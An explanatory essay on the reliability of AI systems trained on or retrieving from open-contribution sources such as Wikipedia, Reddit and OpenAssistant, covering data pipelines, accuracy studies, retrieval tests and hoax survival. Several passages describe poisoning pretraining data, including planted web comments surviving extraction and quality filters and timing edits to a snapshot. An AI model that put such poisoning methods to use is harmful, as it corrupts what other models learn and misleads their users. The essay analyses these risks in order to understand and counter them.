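# Reliability of AI built on open, unvetted contributions

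## Open-contribution knowledge bases and how AI systems use them

An open-contribution knowledge base is a collection of text or data that outsiders can add to or change without anyone first checking who they are or what they know. Wikipedia is the best-known example. Its sister project Wikidata holds facts in machine-readable form, Stack Overflow collects programmers' questions and answers, and Reddit hosts discussion forums on almost everything. The comment sections under news articles and blog posts also fit this definition.

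Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on copies of these collections, and many systems also look up live pages while composing an answer. A contributor's mistake can therefore appear in an answer without the reader knowing where it came from. How often that happens depends on who checks the text and how it is processed before it reaches the model.

### Voluntary, open, unvetted

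Complaints about unvetted volunteer content tend to conflate three properties. A collection is *voluntary* when its contributors work without pay, *open* when nobody checks their identity or competence before letting them in, and *unvetted* when nobody checks a contribution before it goes public. Vetting more broadly means any check on a contributor or a contribution, before or after publication, so a page can be unvetted when it appears and still be vetted heavily in the following hour.

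A source can easily have some of these properties without the others. A scientific journal may take submissions from anyone and pay neither authors nor referees, but it publishes nothing until the referees have read it. A marketing firm is paid to plant praise for a client in blog comments, which often appear without review.

Most collections fall somewhere between the extremes:

| Collection | Unpaid? | Who can contribute | Checks before publication | Checks after publication |
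|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Almost entirely | Anyone, on most pages | Automatic edit filters; locks on some pages | Bots, volunteer patrollers, readers |
| Wikidata | Almost entirely | Anyone, on most entries | Edit filters; locks on some entries | Patrollers; automatic checks for implausible values |
| Stack Overflow | Yes | Anyone who signs up | Few for questions and answers; reviewers approve newcomers' edits to other people's posts | Votes, review queues, moderators |
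| Reddit | Mostly | Anyone who signs up | Varies by forum; some hold posts for a moderator | Votes, volunteer moderators |
| Public comment sections | Mostly, apart from paid promotion | Varies by site | Varies by site | Varies by site |
| OpenAssistant (training dialogues) | Yes | Anyone who signed up | Other volunteers label messages; moderators review flagged ones | The released file stays as it is |

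Wikipedia is known as the encyclopedia anyone can edit, but it has several checks on edits. *You Shall Not Publish* (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020) sorts the checks on the English edition by how soon they act. The first are edit filters, which are patterns that the software compares with an edit before saving it. A match can tag the edit, warn the editor or block the edit. Filter 50, for instance, reacts when someone without an established account adds text with at least five capital letters in a row to an article. Wikipedia's guidelines reserve blocking for severe cases, so most of the checking happens after an edit is live. Bots assess the edit within seconds. Patrollers then use software that queues suspicious edits for review. Editors who watch a particular page, or ordinary readers, catch some of the remaining bad edits.

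*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure that vandalism lasts only a few minutes on average. That average can only include edits that somebody caught, so it leaves out errors no one has noticed, such as a plausible wrong date.

For some pages, Wikipedia's guideline on reviewing pending changes also asks human reviewers to decide whether a new revision is acceptable for public view before it is published. But according to the 2024 version of Wikipedia's page on pending changes caveats, the interface through which search engines read articles always returns the newest revision, approved or not. An AI system that read Wikipedia through the same interface would get any unreviewed edits.

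OpenAssistant, a project to build a free training set for chatbots, had the opposite combination of open admission and checks before release. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes how over 13,500 volunteers wrote example dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant. Several other volunteers labelled each opening prompt before the conversation could grow. The system automatically removed messages that several people flagged as spam, and human moderators reviewed those flagged for things like hate speech or personal data. The moderators also had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the complaints against them. At release, 10,968 of the 66,497 conversations had gone through the whole process, and the project recommended those for most purposes. However, the people doing the checking were mostly unvetted volunteers themselves.

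Comment sections vary most in how open they are. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that about 23% of the pages with comments they found in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had forms that accept posts without an account. The figure is rough because the paper's main text and appendix give different sample sizes, and some sites may have defences against automated posting that a saved page does not show.

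### Three routes into an AI system

Pretraining takes in more text than any other route. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts each next word in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. Developers cannot train on a collection that keeps changing, so they use a snapshot, a copy taken at one moment. Carlini and colleagues point out that later corrections do not reach the copy. If a snapshot copies a page after a false edit goes live but before an editor reverts it, the falsehood stays in the snapshot.

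Open contributions can also enter after pretraining, when developers turn the raw text predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, they train it further on example dialogues, which volunteers can write, as they did for OpenAssistant. Volunteers can also rate answers. On Chatbot Arena, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) discusses as a case of open participation, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. Developers can then train a model to give the kind of answer people preferred.

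Volunteer dialogues make up a small part of the tuning data for at least one current family of models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists the tuning data for Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Of about 2.1 million example dialogues, 7,132 (roughly 0.3%) come from OpenAssistant. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before it answers, the developers kept only the volunteers' prompts and had another model, DeepSeek R1, write the replies, so factual errors in the volunteers' replies do not affect its training.

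Retrieval gives a model text to use without training it on that text. When a user asks a question, the system searches for pages or passages that seem to match and gives them to the model to answer from. The filters that developers apply to training data do not screen these pages unless someone builds similar ones into the search. Because this requires no new training, a false sentence on a live page can reach an answer very soon after someone posts it, and it stops reaching answers once an editor removes it and the search index updates.

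### From web page to training text

Most companies don't publish their pretraining recipes. The Allen Institute described its own in *Olmo 3* (2025), with document counts for the main steps, so readers can follow what happens to a web page on its way into the Dolma 3 corpus.

The process starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves what it finds. The institute got most of its web text from 104 snapshots collected by Common Crawl up to the end of 2024. These snapshots held 252.6 billion documents.

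Text extraction software then strips away the page's code and keeps the readable text, ideally without menus and other boilerplate. It often keeps reader comments too. When Graf and colleagues swapped test messages into the comment sections of saved pages, 71.9% of the messages survived extraction.

Crude rule-based filters then discard any page that is too short or too long, has too many symbols, is repetitive, or has an address on a blocklist for spam or adult content. A language classifier keeps only English pages. These steps cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents.

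Removing duplicates eliminates three quarters of what is left. The software compares short fingerprints of the documents to find exact copies, then looks for near-copies, and finally cuts long passages that recur across the corpus. About 9.7 billion documents remain. The institute kept the most recently crawled document from each group of near-copies. That rule favours the newer version of a page, whether the latest change corrected an error or vandalized the page.

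For finer sorting, the institute used a quality filter, a small classifier trained to tell good text from ordinary web text, to rank the pages within each of 24 topics. The examples of good text included ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, so an open-contribution source helped set the standard for the rest of the web. The classifier learns to recognize good writing, not to check facts. In one of the tests by Graf and colleagues, a comment claiming that there is no gravity in Australia passed with a score about 300 times the threshold.

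In the same tests, the filters removed most pages, at about the same rate whether the comments were planted or genuine. Of the pages whose planted comments had survived extraction, 28.8% passed the rule filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter, so about 5.5% passed all three stages. The rate for pages with their original comments was 7.2%, and the difference was not significant.

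The last step, weighting, sets how often each kind of text appears in training. The institute trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how well each did on a set of tasks, and used the results to predict the best proportions. It also dropped low-ranked web pages and repeated the highest-ranked ones up to seven times. The final mixture has 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 3.87 billion documents, and no step in the process checks the claims in them against evidence.

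Wikipedia and the textbook project Wikibooks together supply 0.067% of the documents in the Dolma 3 pool, compared with about 97% from the web crawl. In the final mixture, they supply 0.04% of the tokens and the web crawl supplies 76.1%. The copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, well over a year before the crawl ended.

Wikipedia and Reddit contribute more than their share of the main run's data suggests, however. After that run, the institute trained its models on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, a stage known as midtraining. Of this material, 3.0% was question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from Wikipedia passages, and 5.9% was multiple-choice questions that another model had written from Reddit threads. Midtraining therefore used more Wikipedia-derived text than the main run did (3.0 billion tokens against 2.5 billion). Developers have a reason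 to want such material, because adding the Reddit questions in a small trial raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 55.6 to 58.8, though mathematics scores fell slightly.

### The argument against reliability

These routes give rise to a simple argument that AI systems of this kind are untrustworthy at the root. It has five premises:

1. Anyone can add content to an open-contribution knowledge base without a prior check.
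2. Some false additions stay long enough for someone to copy them.
3. AI systems take them in, through training or retrieval.
4. Once in, they change the answers.
5. The answers flow back into the knowledge bases and make the next round worse.

Therefore AI built this way cannot be reliable.

The argument does not depend on whether contributors are paid or mean harm. Premise 1 would still hold if Wikipedia paid its editors, because it rests on open admission and the lack of a check before publication. The false additions in premise 2 include honest mistakes as well as data poisoning, which means placing content in a collection to change what an AI system does. Whether a falsehood reaches an AI system depends on how long it stays up and whether a snapshot or a search happens in that time.

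A false page might pass every filter and still not change an AI system's answers, because thousands of other pages contradict it or because nobody asks the model about the subject. Premise 4 therefore needs evidence about what models do, and a count of the documents that pass the filters cannot provide it.

Premise 5 adds feedback to the argument. People post machine-written text on the same sites from which developers take their next snapshot, and a later model learns from it, so the damage gets worse with each round. Without this feedback, bad edits could still lead to bad answers, but the damage could settle at some level, high or low. Researchers use the term model collapse for a loss of quality or variety in models trained over several generations on the output of earlier ones, though their definitions differ.

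The conclusion is also stronger than saying that such systems make mistakes. "Cannot" rules out every remedy, so the argument holds only if enough false content would get past Wikipedia's patrollers, the pipeline's filters, and any better checks someone might add.

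## What reliability means for a source and for an AI answer

Before anyone can judge whether AI built on open contributions "cannot be reliable", the word needs pinning down. People use it for at least five properties of a source:

- *Accuracy* is the share of its claims that are true.
- *Consistency* is the share of its claims that nothing else in the source contradicts.
- *Verifiability* is the share of its claims that the cited references support.
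- *Coverage* is the share of readers' questions that it has an answer to.
- *Robustness* is how well the other four hold up when someone tries to corrupt the source.

A source can do well on one of these and badly on another, and an AI system that uses it can do better or worse than the source itself.

### A true sentence with the wrong citation

Wikipedia editors say that a claim fails verification when its cited source exists but doesn't support it. *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a public work log on Wikimedia Phabricator, discusses a sentence added to Wikipedia that says Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands on a major label when it signed to A&M Records in 1989. The Wikimedia staff member who keeps the log counts four separate claims in that sentence. A cited article might confirm that the band signed to A&M but not mention the year. The sentence would still be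 true, but a reader couldn't confirm all of it from the citation.

He checked 51 such additions by hand, all from people with fewer than ten edits. The sources fully supported about 30% of them, partly supported 25% and did not support another 25%. The rest cited pages in other languages or pages he could not read. He thought most of the partly supported statements were probably true. But these were the least experienced editors, and a volunteer who ran a similar check on a different sample found far fewer unsupported claims.

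A citation can fully support a sentence even when the cited paper is unsound. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) examines citations to research that journals have since withdrawn. According to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, editors took a median of 3.68 years to correct citations that predated the retraction.

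### The 2005 comparison with Britannica

The best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy appeared in the science journal Nature in December 2005, in Jim Giles's report "Internet encyclopaedias go head to head". The journal paired Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica entries on the same scientific subjects and sent each pair to an expert, without saying which entry came from where. Of 50 pairs, 42 came back with usable reviews. From these reviews, Nature's news team counted 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica. The Signpost's *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* (2005) gives the averages as 3.9 and 2.9 per article. The experts found only eight serious errors, four in each encyclopedia.

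Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded a full retraction from Nature. Britannica's editors complained that Nature had sent reviewers text from a yearbook and a student edition, combined two entries into one "article", and given one reviewer only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids. They also objected that Nature had not checked its reviewers' assertions and had counted minor and major errors alike. Britannica pointed out that Nature claimed in its headline that Wikipedia "comes close", though its own figures showed about a third more inaccuracies in Wikipedia. Nature published a response.

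The complaint about excerpts is serious, because an expert who sees only an introduction will report omissions that the full article doesn't have, which would make Britannica look worse than it was. The failure to check the reviewers' work matters less to the comparison, because they did not know which encyclopedia they were reading and their mistakes had no obvious reason to favor either one.

Even without design flaws, the Nature study could not show what share of claims are true, because it counted the errors in each article but not the claims. Its error counts also included omissions, which concern coverage rather than accuracy, and it tested only science articles. *Measuring Verifiability in Online Information* (2015) mentions two small studies with worse results for Wikipedia, one on nine history articles and one on ten costly medical conditions. That paper also gives Nature's sample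 as 21 articles when Nature reported 42, which shows that academic papers, like volunteer-written articles, can misreport their sources.

### Contradictions, citations and gaps

Contradictions are easier to find in bulk than falsehoods, because both conflicting statements are already in the encyclopedia. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a tool that uses a language model to search Wikipedia for anything that conflicts with a given statement. They drew 700 short factual statements at random from a November 2024 copy of the English edition. The tool flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). This is a lower bound, since the tool may have missed some contradictions.

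In one of the team's examples, a French nobleman received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515 according to one article, but a table in another dates the title's creation 23 years earlier. More than half of the contradictions in a larger set that the team collected from important articles involved numbers. In almost a quarter of the whole set, the two figures differed by one, often a year.

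The 3.3% figure is the share of sampled statements that contradict another statement, not the share of Wikipedia that is false. When two statements contradict each other, usually at least one is false, but the sampled one may be true. If every false statement contradicted exactly one true statement, only half of the 3.3% would be false. The method also can't find a wrong date that appears in only one article, because nothing contradicts it. The paper's rates by subject run from 5.6% for mathematics to 17.7% for history, which is hard to reconcile with 3.3% overall.

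These contradictions also get into the tests used to grade AI systems, because many answer keys come from Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that 4.0% of the examples in AmbigQA, a question-answering test, conflict with something else in the same copy of Wikipedia, as do 7.3% of the claims marked as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking test. A system that finds the conflicting article and answers "refuted" is marked wrong, even though it may be right. Small differences between high scores on such tests may therefore mean very little.

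Wikipedia does worse on citations than on consistency. Its rules require editors to back up information with reliable secondary sources, but Redi (2019) notes in *Citation Needed* that articles don't always comply. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) broke 1,485 biographies into small claims and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether the evidence supported each one. Among claims in the body of the articles that cited a freely readable page, 26.5% had no support on that page. Among claims in the introductions, 19.3% had no support in the body of the same article. The figures in the paper's 2026 version are about 30% and 22%.

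Many of those claims are probably true. Some introductions give a birth date that the body doesn't repeat, and in other cases the missing evidence may be in a neighbouring citation. People also disagree about what counts as support. When three of the researchers judged 160 claims, their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Machine-written articles seem to fail more often. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports failed verification in over two-thirds of a group of student articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written.

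Gaps in coverage can look like errors. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checks encyclopedia articles that language models write from memory. In one case, Wikipedia supported four of an article's ten claims, contradicted none and had nothing on the other six. A wider set of web pages supported five of those six. The same pattern appears across the project. For GPT-5-mini, the share of claims with support falls from 88.6% on well-covered subjects to 78.6% where Wikipedia is thin. But among claims the evidence could settle, the share that were right dropped by at most 1.1 points for any model. Wikipedia's smaller language editions have problems beyond thin coverage. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues ran the non-English editions through filters meant for messy web text, and the filters removed a large part of them.

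### Why a better source may not give a better answer

A model can learn from flawless text and still make mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a version of this. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't memorized them can only guess. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every date in that text is correct.

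Repeating facts in training helps a model recall them, but it takes a lot of text. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) trained a small Llama model on 8 trillion tokens, half of them study material derived from Wikipedia. The model's score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, so it still failed on more than three-quarters of the questions. *FactNet* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older model, on about 2,000 facts without letting it look anything up. It got 22.4% wrong in English and 44.1% wrong in the third tier of languages.

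A model can also be right where a page is wrong. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) includes a calculation that explains part of this. Suppose half the documents give the right answer to a question, and the other half spread their errors evenly over *N* different wrong answers. A model that copies these proportions gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/*N*, so the right answer is the most likely single answer whenever *N* is at least 2. If all the wrong documents make the same mistake, *N* is 1 and the right and wrong answers are equally likely.

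The paper tests whether models prefer the truth beyond this splitting effect by comparing the probability of the right answer with the total probability of the wrong ones. Small models trained from scratch on mathematics gave the right answer 59.0% of the combined probability at 86 million parameters, and no more than chance at 26 million or fewer. The effect is modest, and it may not carry over to facts like birthdays, which have no equivalent of the rules that correct mathematical solutions share and random errors break.

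The same tendency can make a model reject a true claim that sounds false, for example, that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested a model on surprising truths and common misconceptions at different points in its training. The model switched back and forth between tracking what was true and what sounded true.

### Tests with and without looking things up

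Retrieval gives the model a page to read, so it depends less on memory. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested how much this helps with 225 facts that changed after the models' training data ended. They took athletes' new clubs and people's deaths from Wikipedia and checked them against Wikidata. Other facts came from company filings, drug labels and similar records. The models had to judge claims that gave either the old value or the new one. Without search, they got 46% to 58% right, about what guessing would give. With the same ten search results for each fact, they got 77% to 94% right. (These figures leave out cases where a model declined to answer.)

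A smaller experiment separated finding a page from using it. Walters and colleagues gave three models 50 outdated claims, each naming an athlete's former club, so the right verdict was always "inaccurate". The table shows how often each model accepted these claims. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

| Model | No evidence | Correct Wikipedia page in the prompt | List of search results |
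|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 | 11 of 47 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 | 16 of 49 |

The correct page nearly eliminated the errors of the first two models. But qwen3-8b, the smallest, accepted more outdated claims with the page than without any evidence. All three did worse with a list of search results than with the page, and two did worse with the list than with no evidence. In its 14 failures, gemma-4-31b relied on the short previews in the results and never opened a page. For about 70% of the sports facts, at least one preview named the old club.

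The team also measured how strongly each layer of the models favoured the old and new clubs. In qwen3-8b's failures, the new club was ahead for several of the upper layers until the old one overtook it near the end, so the page had influenced the model, but not enough to change its answer.

These wrong answers often cited pages with the right information. When models answered open questions with an outdated value and cited a source for it, 27 of 33 citations led to a page that contradicted the answer, so a reader who checked the page would have caught the mistake.

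Very tidy sources give better results. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) used PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata, and wrote each fact in short template sentences for the system to search. The search found the answer for 98% of the questions, and the model answered 97% correctly. When the experimenters cut the same material into chunks, as commercial systems do, retrieval did worse than models trained on the facts, which scored 82% to 90% depending on their size.

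How much retrieval adds also depends on what the model already knows. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, *NanoKnow* (2026) found that supplying a passage multiplied accuracy by 4.4 for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) similarly found that research tools raised Gemma 4's score on 250 fusion physics questions from 34.7 to 48.5, but GPT-5.4's only from 63.2 to 63.9. However, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found that retrieved medical texts often made small models less accurate.

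Retrieval can also remove the protection a model gets from training on many sources, because it puts a few passages directly into the model's prompt. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested six models on questions about networks of linked facts and reports that they did not detect when the supplied facts were wrong.

### How errors add up

Suppose, for illustration, that 97% of a source's claims are true and that a model reports them faithfully 95% of the time. These are round numbers, not measurements, and the 97% is unrelated to the 3.3% contradiction rate.

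For an AI to answer correctly about a single claim, the source must be right and the model must report it faithfully. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that neither occurs is 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215, or about 92%. This ignores the rare cases where a misreading turns a false claim into a true one. If the model could also correct half of the source's errors, the figure would rise by 1.5 points, to 93.65%.

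Now suppose an answer combines five independent claims and is right only if all five are. The chance that it is right is 0.9215⁵, or about 66%. A perfect source alone would raise this to 0.95⁵, or 77%, and a perfect model alone would raise it to 0.97⁵, or 86%. Fixing the model helps more than fixing the source in this example, but neither is enough to get a five-claim answer right 95% of the time. Each claim would have to be right about 99% of the time to reach that level.

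Errors are often not independent. If all five claims come from one page, they may well all be wrong when the page is badly out of date, and may all be right when it is good. For the same accuracy per claim, this clustering means that more answers are entirely right. In the extreme case, where the five claims are either all right or all wrong, the chance of an entirely right answer goes back up to 92%.

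### Reliable enough for what?

Whether 92% is good enough depends on what happens when the answer is wrong. Suppose someone gains one unit by acting on a right answer, loses *L* units by acting on a wrong one, and gains or loses nothing by ignoring it. Acting on the single claim is better on average than ignoring it if 0.9215 is more than 0.0785 × *L*, so the loss can be up to about 12 times the gain. For the five-claim answer, the limit is about twice the gain. The loss from a wrong album date in a music quiz is well within both limits, but the loss from a missed warning on a drug label probably exceeds them.

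Errors matter less when readers check the evidence themselves. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to 'generate or rewrite' articles* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's view that Wikipedia is a powerful tool for finding primary sources, as long as people don't cite it directly. Someone who uses it that way needs good coverage and citations that lead to the evidence, but can tolerate a few false sentences. Similarly, a pharmacist who asks an AI system about a drug loses only a few minutes to a wrong answer, provided they check the official label every time.

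## When many unvetted contributors produce accurate knowledge

The examples above assumed their sources were accurate. An open-contribution knowledge base can become accurate in two ways without vetting its contributors first. Several people can judge the same claim, so most of their mistakes cancel out, or one person can publish a mistake and another can fix it. Stack Overflow's votes and OpenAssistant's labels work the first way. Wikipedia relies mostly on the second, because an article shows whatever the last editor saved, even if ten earlier editors would have disagreed.

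### Majority votes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority can be much more accurate than its members. His jury theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of them right. It assumes that each voter is more likely than not to be right and that voters err independently, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

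For example, suppose 11 contributors judge whether a date in an article is correct, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are. There are 462 ways to pick six people out of 11, so the chance of exactly six right answers is 462 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3⁵, or 13.2%. Adding the chances of seven through 11 right answers brings the total to about 92%. If each contributor were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 25% of the time, less often than any one member.

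Now suppose all 11 copy the date from the same website half the time, and that website is also right 70% of the time. When they copy, their 11 votes carry no more information than one. Overall, the majority is right about 81% of the time (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.70). Even an unlimited crowd would reach only 85%, because it would still be wrong whenever it copied a wrong date.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that competence and independence are in tension. For example, people who have all read the standard reference work on a subject get more answers right, but they repeat its errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann attribute the conclusion that huge groups are infallible to unjustified premises, but they defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable.

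In an experiment in *Disinformation on the Web*, by Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), people looked at pairs of Wikipedia articles, one real and one about something that does not exist, and tried to pick out the hoax without searching the web. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they met the first premise on average. But they tended to trust well-formatted articles, so a neatly formatted hoax would probably fool most of them, and a vote would not help.

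A person can deliberately break independence by using several accounts. If one person controls four of the 11 accounts and uses them all to support a false date, the majority is right only when at least six of the seven honest contributors are right. The chance of that is about 33%, down from 92%.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A simple majority vote gives careful and careless contributors the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each person's accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone, when nobody knows the right answers.

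In a small example, Ana, Ben and Carla each mark the same 20 claims as true or false. All three agree on 10 claims. The other two outvote Ana on two claims, Ben on four and Carla on four.

1. Start by assuming that the majority is always right. Ana then has 18 right answers out of 20 (90%), and Ben and Carla have 16 each (80%).
2. Use these estimates to weigh the votes. Someone who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, and someone who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. On the two claims where Ana stands alone, the weight on her side is 9 and the weight against her is 4 × 4 = 16. If true and false were equally likely to begin with, her chance of being right is 9/25, or 36%.
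3. Count the right answers again, with partial credit. Ana now gets 0.36 of a point for each of those two claims, and Ben and Carla get 0.64. After the same treatment of the other 18 claims, the estimates are 89% for Ana and 76% for Ben and Carla.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. They settle at about 95% for Ana and 72% for the others, and Ana's chance of being right when she stands alone rises to 72%.

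The method overrules the majority on two claims because Ana agrees with each of the others on 14 claims, while Ben and Carla agree with each other on only 12. If Ben and Carla were the accurate ones, they would agree more often.

Twenty claims are far too few for a firm estimate. The full method keeps separate error rates for each kind of answer, since some people approve almost everything. It still depends on Condorcet's premises. If Ben and Carla copied the same bad website, they would agree on nearly everything, and the method would rate them highly and Ana poorly. Agreement alone also cannot distinguish a group that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong, so starting from the majority's answers means assuming that the group is mostly right.

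### The balance between new errors and corrections

One knowledgeable reader can fix a published mistake, such as a wrong date, even if most readers don't know the right answer, provided nobody undoes the correction. The number of errors at any moment therefore depends on how fast new ones arrive and how long each one lasts.

Say people add *a* errors a day, and each stays up for *w* days on average. Over *T* days, *a* × *T* errors arrive, and together they spend *a* × *T* × *w* days on the site. Dividing by *T* gives the average number present at any one time:

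standing errors = *a* × *w*

This holds for any mixture of short and long lifetimes, as long as both rates stay steady for long enough. With 1,000 new errors a day and an average lifetime of five days, there are 5,000 uncorrected errors at any time. If arrivals double, perhaps because machine writing makes it easier to add text, and the average lifetime rises to eight days because volunteers are busier, the total more than triples to 2,000 × 8 = 16,000.

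The number of uncorrected errors may also keep growing instead of settling at a new level. If volunteers can fix at most 1,500 errors a day and 2,000 arrive, the backlog grows by 500 a day.

A snapshot copies the errors standing when someone takes it, so the average lifetime matters for AI training too. (An attacker who knows when the next snapshot is due can get by with a much shorter lifetime.)

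### How long errors last

Kumar and colleagues measured how long 21,218 since-deleted hoax articles lasted on the English Wikipedia before editors flagged them. Since 2007, trusted editors have checked new articles in a process called patrol, usually within an hour of creation. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, 92% within a day and 96% within a month. About 1% lasted more than a year.

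The longer a hoax had survived, the more likely it was to keep surviving. One that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never happened, held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years.

In the balance above, the rare long-lived hoaxes add far more to the average lifetime than the common short-lived ones. The 1% that lasted over a year add at least 0.01 × 365 = 3.65 days, while the 90% flagged within an hour add less than 0.04 days. Patrolling new articles faster would therefore hardly change the number of hoaxes present at any moment, but searching old articles could reduce it a lot.

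These figures cover only hoaxes that someone found. They also leave out false statements in otherwise genuine articles, which Wikipedia has no standard way to tag individually.

A small study of vandalism shows the same pattern. Cobb (2009), in *Study of vandalism survival times*, checked 100 random articles for their most recent clear case of vandalism and found vandalism in 25 of them. The median time to correction was four minutes, which fits the average of "a few minutes" that Carlini and colleagues cite. But the mean for the 23 corrected cases was a little over five days, and one case that lasted 106 days accounts for 89% of their combined lifetime. One of the two uncorrected cases had stood for more than two years.

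The number of errors standing in Wikipedia at any moment depends on the mean time that vandalism lasts. Cobb called this mean meaningless because it doesn't show how long vandalism typically lasts, which is a fair criticism. The curve that Cobb fitted to the data has such a long tail that its mean is infinite. If the true mean were infinite, standing vandalism would keep growing as Wikipedia aged. Twenty-five cases are too few to establish this, but they are enough to show that the median is a poor guide to how much vandalism a snapshot contains.

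Planted errors give a better idea of what editors miss, because the experimenter knows about every one. The philosopher P. D. Magnus inserted small falsehoods into Wikipedia biographies of philosophers, and Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, reports that editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours. Editors who found one falsehood and then checked the same user's other changes caught 20% to 25%. Among the falsehoods that editors caught, the median response took two and a quarter hours. Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the test and found "surprisingly similar results". Both tests were small and covered one subject, but they suggest that at least half of such plausible errors survive for two days, far more than one would expect from the hoax figures.

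Some errors appear without anyone editing the page. When a journal retracts a paper, a Wikipedia article that cites it then rests on bad evidence, but patrollers who watch for suspicious edits have no edit to check. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, 51.5% of the 1,181 citations examined were of this kind. Editors added another 20.1% after the retraction without warning readers about it. The median lifetime is more than three and a half years, but it varies widely between fields. Retraction Watch gives medians of 228 days for the physical sciences, 1,846 for the health sciences and 2,720 for the life sciences.

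Automated checks seem to help editors correct citations of retracted papers. Editors tended to fix a citation sooner if RetractionBot, a program that compares Wikipedia's references with a database of retractions, had flagged it. They also tended to fix it sooner if the paper was free to read. They were slower to correct citations of papers that academics cited often, perhaps because such papers seemed more trustworthy.

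### Few readers, or the wrong readers

If corrections depend on somebody noticing, errors should last longer on pages that few people read. The evidence supports this only weakly. In Magnus's first test, corrections took about twice as long on the less prominent articles. Kumar and colleagues also found that hoaxes with more daily views tended to disappear sooner, but the correlation was only −0.23, and 24 hoaxes were each viewed more than 10,000 times before anyone flagged them.

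Readers help catch errors only if they know enough to doubt the page. For most of 15 years, the English Wikipedia article on the Warsaw concentration camp claimed that the camp had gas chambers and that 200,000 people died there. According to the European Jewish Congress's *Wikipedia page on Warsaw death camp was 15-year old hoax*, both claims are unfounded, yet the article drew over 500,000 views and the claims spread to other articles and a dozen other languages. The hoax study would not have counted these false claims because the camp itself was real.

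Articles on the Russia-Ukraine war did better, despite being an obvious target for propaganda. Hindi (2024), in *Study*, reports that University of Michigan researchers found their quality fairly high during the first year of the war. Very few people know the death toll of a particular camp in Warsaw well enough to dispute a false figure, but many editors and journalists were following the war closely, so someone was likely to recognize a false claim about it.

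### Croatian Wikipedia

Everything so far assumes that people who spot an error are free to fix it, but on Croatian Wikipedia they often weren't. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) describes how, over about a decade, a small group of editors took control of the site and added content that matched the narratives of the Croatian far right. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, published an assessment in which an outside expert called this "project capture".

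The site had review throughout this period, but the group controlled the review. Administrators on Wikipedia can delete pages, lock them against editing and block accounts. According to a summary of the research quoted in The Signpost (2024), the group banned and blocked people who disagreed and ran a network of fake accounts that made its policies look popular. In *Croatian Wikipedia* (The Signpost, 2021), an editor who worked on the case against the leading administrator, known as Kubura, said that Kubura had an "army of socks", meaning extra accounts that one person runs under different names.

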